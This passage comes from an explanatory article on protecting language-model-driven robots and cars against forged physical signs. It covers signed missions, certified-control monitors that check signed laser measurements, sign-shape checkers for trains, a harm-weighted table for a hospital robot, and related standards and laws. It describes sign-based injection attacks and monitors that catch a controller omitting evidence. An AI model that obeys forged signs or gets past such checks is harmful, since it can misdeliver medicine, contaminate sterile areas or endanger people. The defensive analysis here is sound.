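Signed missions use ordinary program code to decide what is permitted. They need an operator who can answer quickly and a reliable estimate of the robot's position. They don't prevent collisions, so Chepuri and Srivastava add a separate safety check. The robot acts only if both the permission check and the safety check pass.

A collision limit can work without reading any signs. For example, a laser scanner can cut power to the wheels when something is too close, whatever the language model outputs. A zone limit can keep a robot out of a stairwell, but it needs a position estimate that an attacker can't easily falsify. Neither limit would stop the robot from delivering medicine to the wrong nurse.

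A trustworthy limit is harder to build for a car, because deciding whether the road ahead is clear takes complicated software. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) divides the job between a large program that finds evidence and a small one that checks it. Before the car can drive on, the large program has to submit a "certificate" containing laser measurements that show a clear lane. The laser scanner digitally signs its measurements, so the large program can select which ones to submit but can't fabricate any.

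A small program called a monitor then checks that

- every measured point is at least the car's stopping distance away
- the points reach across the full width and height of the lane
- no gap between neighbouring points is larger than a set limit.

If all three are true, nothing wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance. If the controller leaves out the points that hit an obstacle, it creates a gap and the monitor rejects the certificate.

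The monitor had 32 lines of code, while the controller had 2,162. The monitor was small enough for the researchers to prove by hand that its code meets its specification. They also used a program to check the safety argument for rows of up to 100 points.

They tested the design on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow. The controller left out the points that hit the confetti, and the monitor still accepted the certificate when the way was clear. The researchers then changed the controller to ignore plastic cables as well, which stood in for fallen branches. The monitor detected the gaps and stopped the car.

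Jackson and colleagues didn't test any signs, but their monitor should limit the harm a forged one can do. In tests by Burbano and colleagues, a small robotic car received an order to drive on while another vehicle blocked its way. The monitor would have refused that order, because no genuine set of measurements could show a clear lane. But it would accept an empty lane of wet concrete as clear, so the car would still need to obey a "Road Closed" sign. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a fault in the controller can make the monitor stop the car needlessly, which is a problem where stopping is risky.

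*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) applies the idea to sign recognition. After an AI model detects a railway sign, a short program checks that the picture contains two shapes of similar size at the angle expected for that sign. On 28,283 computer-generated images, the check removed all but 5 of the 14,086 false detections made by three versions of the model, but it also removed 13% of the correct ones.

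Those lost detections can be dangerous. In the train simulation by Gruteser and colleagues, adding a checker of this kind to the map of known signals reduced the share of safe runs from 83% to 63%, because it rejected genuine signals. The checker also wouldn't stop a good forgery, since an exact copy of a sign has the right shapes at the right angles.

### Five signs in a hospital

How much proof a robot should require depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do. The table applies this to a hospital delivery robot. The entries are judgements, not test results.

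| Sign | Harm if it is false and the robot obeys | Harm if it is genuine and the robot ignores it | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Station 101 closed, deliver to Station 103" | Medicine reaches the wrong ward or a thief | The robot waits at an empty desk | A new signed mission |
| "Robots may enter" on an operating theatre | The robot contaminates a sterile area | A delivery is late | A signed permission or an entry in the hospital's database |
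| "Wet floor" | The robot loses a minute or two | It slides into someone | None to slow down or go around |
| "Isolation room, do not enter" | A patient's medicine is late | The robot spreads an infection | None to wait outside, but staff must confirm before it enters |
| "Fire, keep this corridor clear" | Deliveries stop on one floor | The robot blocks an escape route | None to move aside, but a signal from the fire alarm system to halt the whole fleet |

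A simple calculation lies behind these choices. If F is the harm from obeying a forgery and G is the harm from ignoring a genuine sign, obeying does less harm on average when

chance that the sign is genuine > F ÷ (F + G)

If ignoring a real wet-floor sign is 99 times as bad as a needless detour, a robot should obey any wet-floor sign with more than a 1% chance of being genuine. But if wrongly entering an operating theatre is 99 times as bad as a late delivery, the robot should be more than 99% sure that it has permission before going in. A printed notice alone can't provide that much certainty, but a valid signature from the hospital might.

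A ten-minute delay hardly matters for clean sheets, but it could matter a great deal for blood on its way to surgery. A robot carrying blood should still wait outside an isolation room, but it should call staff at once to collect the blood.

### What standards and laws require

Feng and colleagues say that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, and ISO 10218, for industrial robots, aim to prevent harm from random hardware failures and software faults. ISO/TS 15066 limits how hard a robot may press against or strike a person. But when a robot correctly reads a forged sign and obeys it, no part has failed. Steinberg and Gal found that neither ISO 10218 nor ISO/TS 15066 addresses attacks that exploit how a language model responds to words.

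The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety, but it covers industrial robots, not hospital delivery robots. ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, deals with AI in safety functions, but it is a technical report and sets no requirements. The US standards agency NIST has an initiative on standards for AI agents, which *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* described as still emerging in April 2026.

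Some vehicle and machinery rules come closer to the problem.

| Rule | Clause | What it says | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 155 on vehicle cybersecurity | Annex 5, threat 4.1 and mitigation M10 | Vehicles must verify that the messages they receive are authentic and unaltered | Binding for new cars in the EU since July 2024 |
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Annex III, section 1.2.1 | Control systems must, where appropriate, withstand foreseeable malicious attempts that lead to a hazardous situation | Due to apply from January 2027 |
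| US cybersecurity guidance for carmakers, from NHTSA | Advice on sensor vulnerabilities | Carmakers should consider sensor manipulation, including altered road signs | Published in 2022, voluntary |
| Colorado traffic code | Section 42-4-603(3) | A properly placed official sign is presumed to have lawful authority behind it unless evidence shows otherwise | In force |

None of these rules specifies how much an unsigned sign may authorise. The UN regulation lists vehicle radio messages and satellite signals as examples of what an attacker might fake. A car can't verify an ordinary printed road sign in the same way, because the sign carries no digital signature. The EU regulation covers attacks that create a hazard, so it might not apply to a forged notice that only leaves a robot waiting in a corridor.

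Colorado's rule also makes it impractical for a self-driving car to accept only authenticated signs there. The state requires automated cars to obey its traffic laws, so a car that waited for proof that a stop sign was authentic before obeying it would break the law at almost every stop sign.
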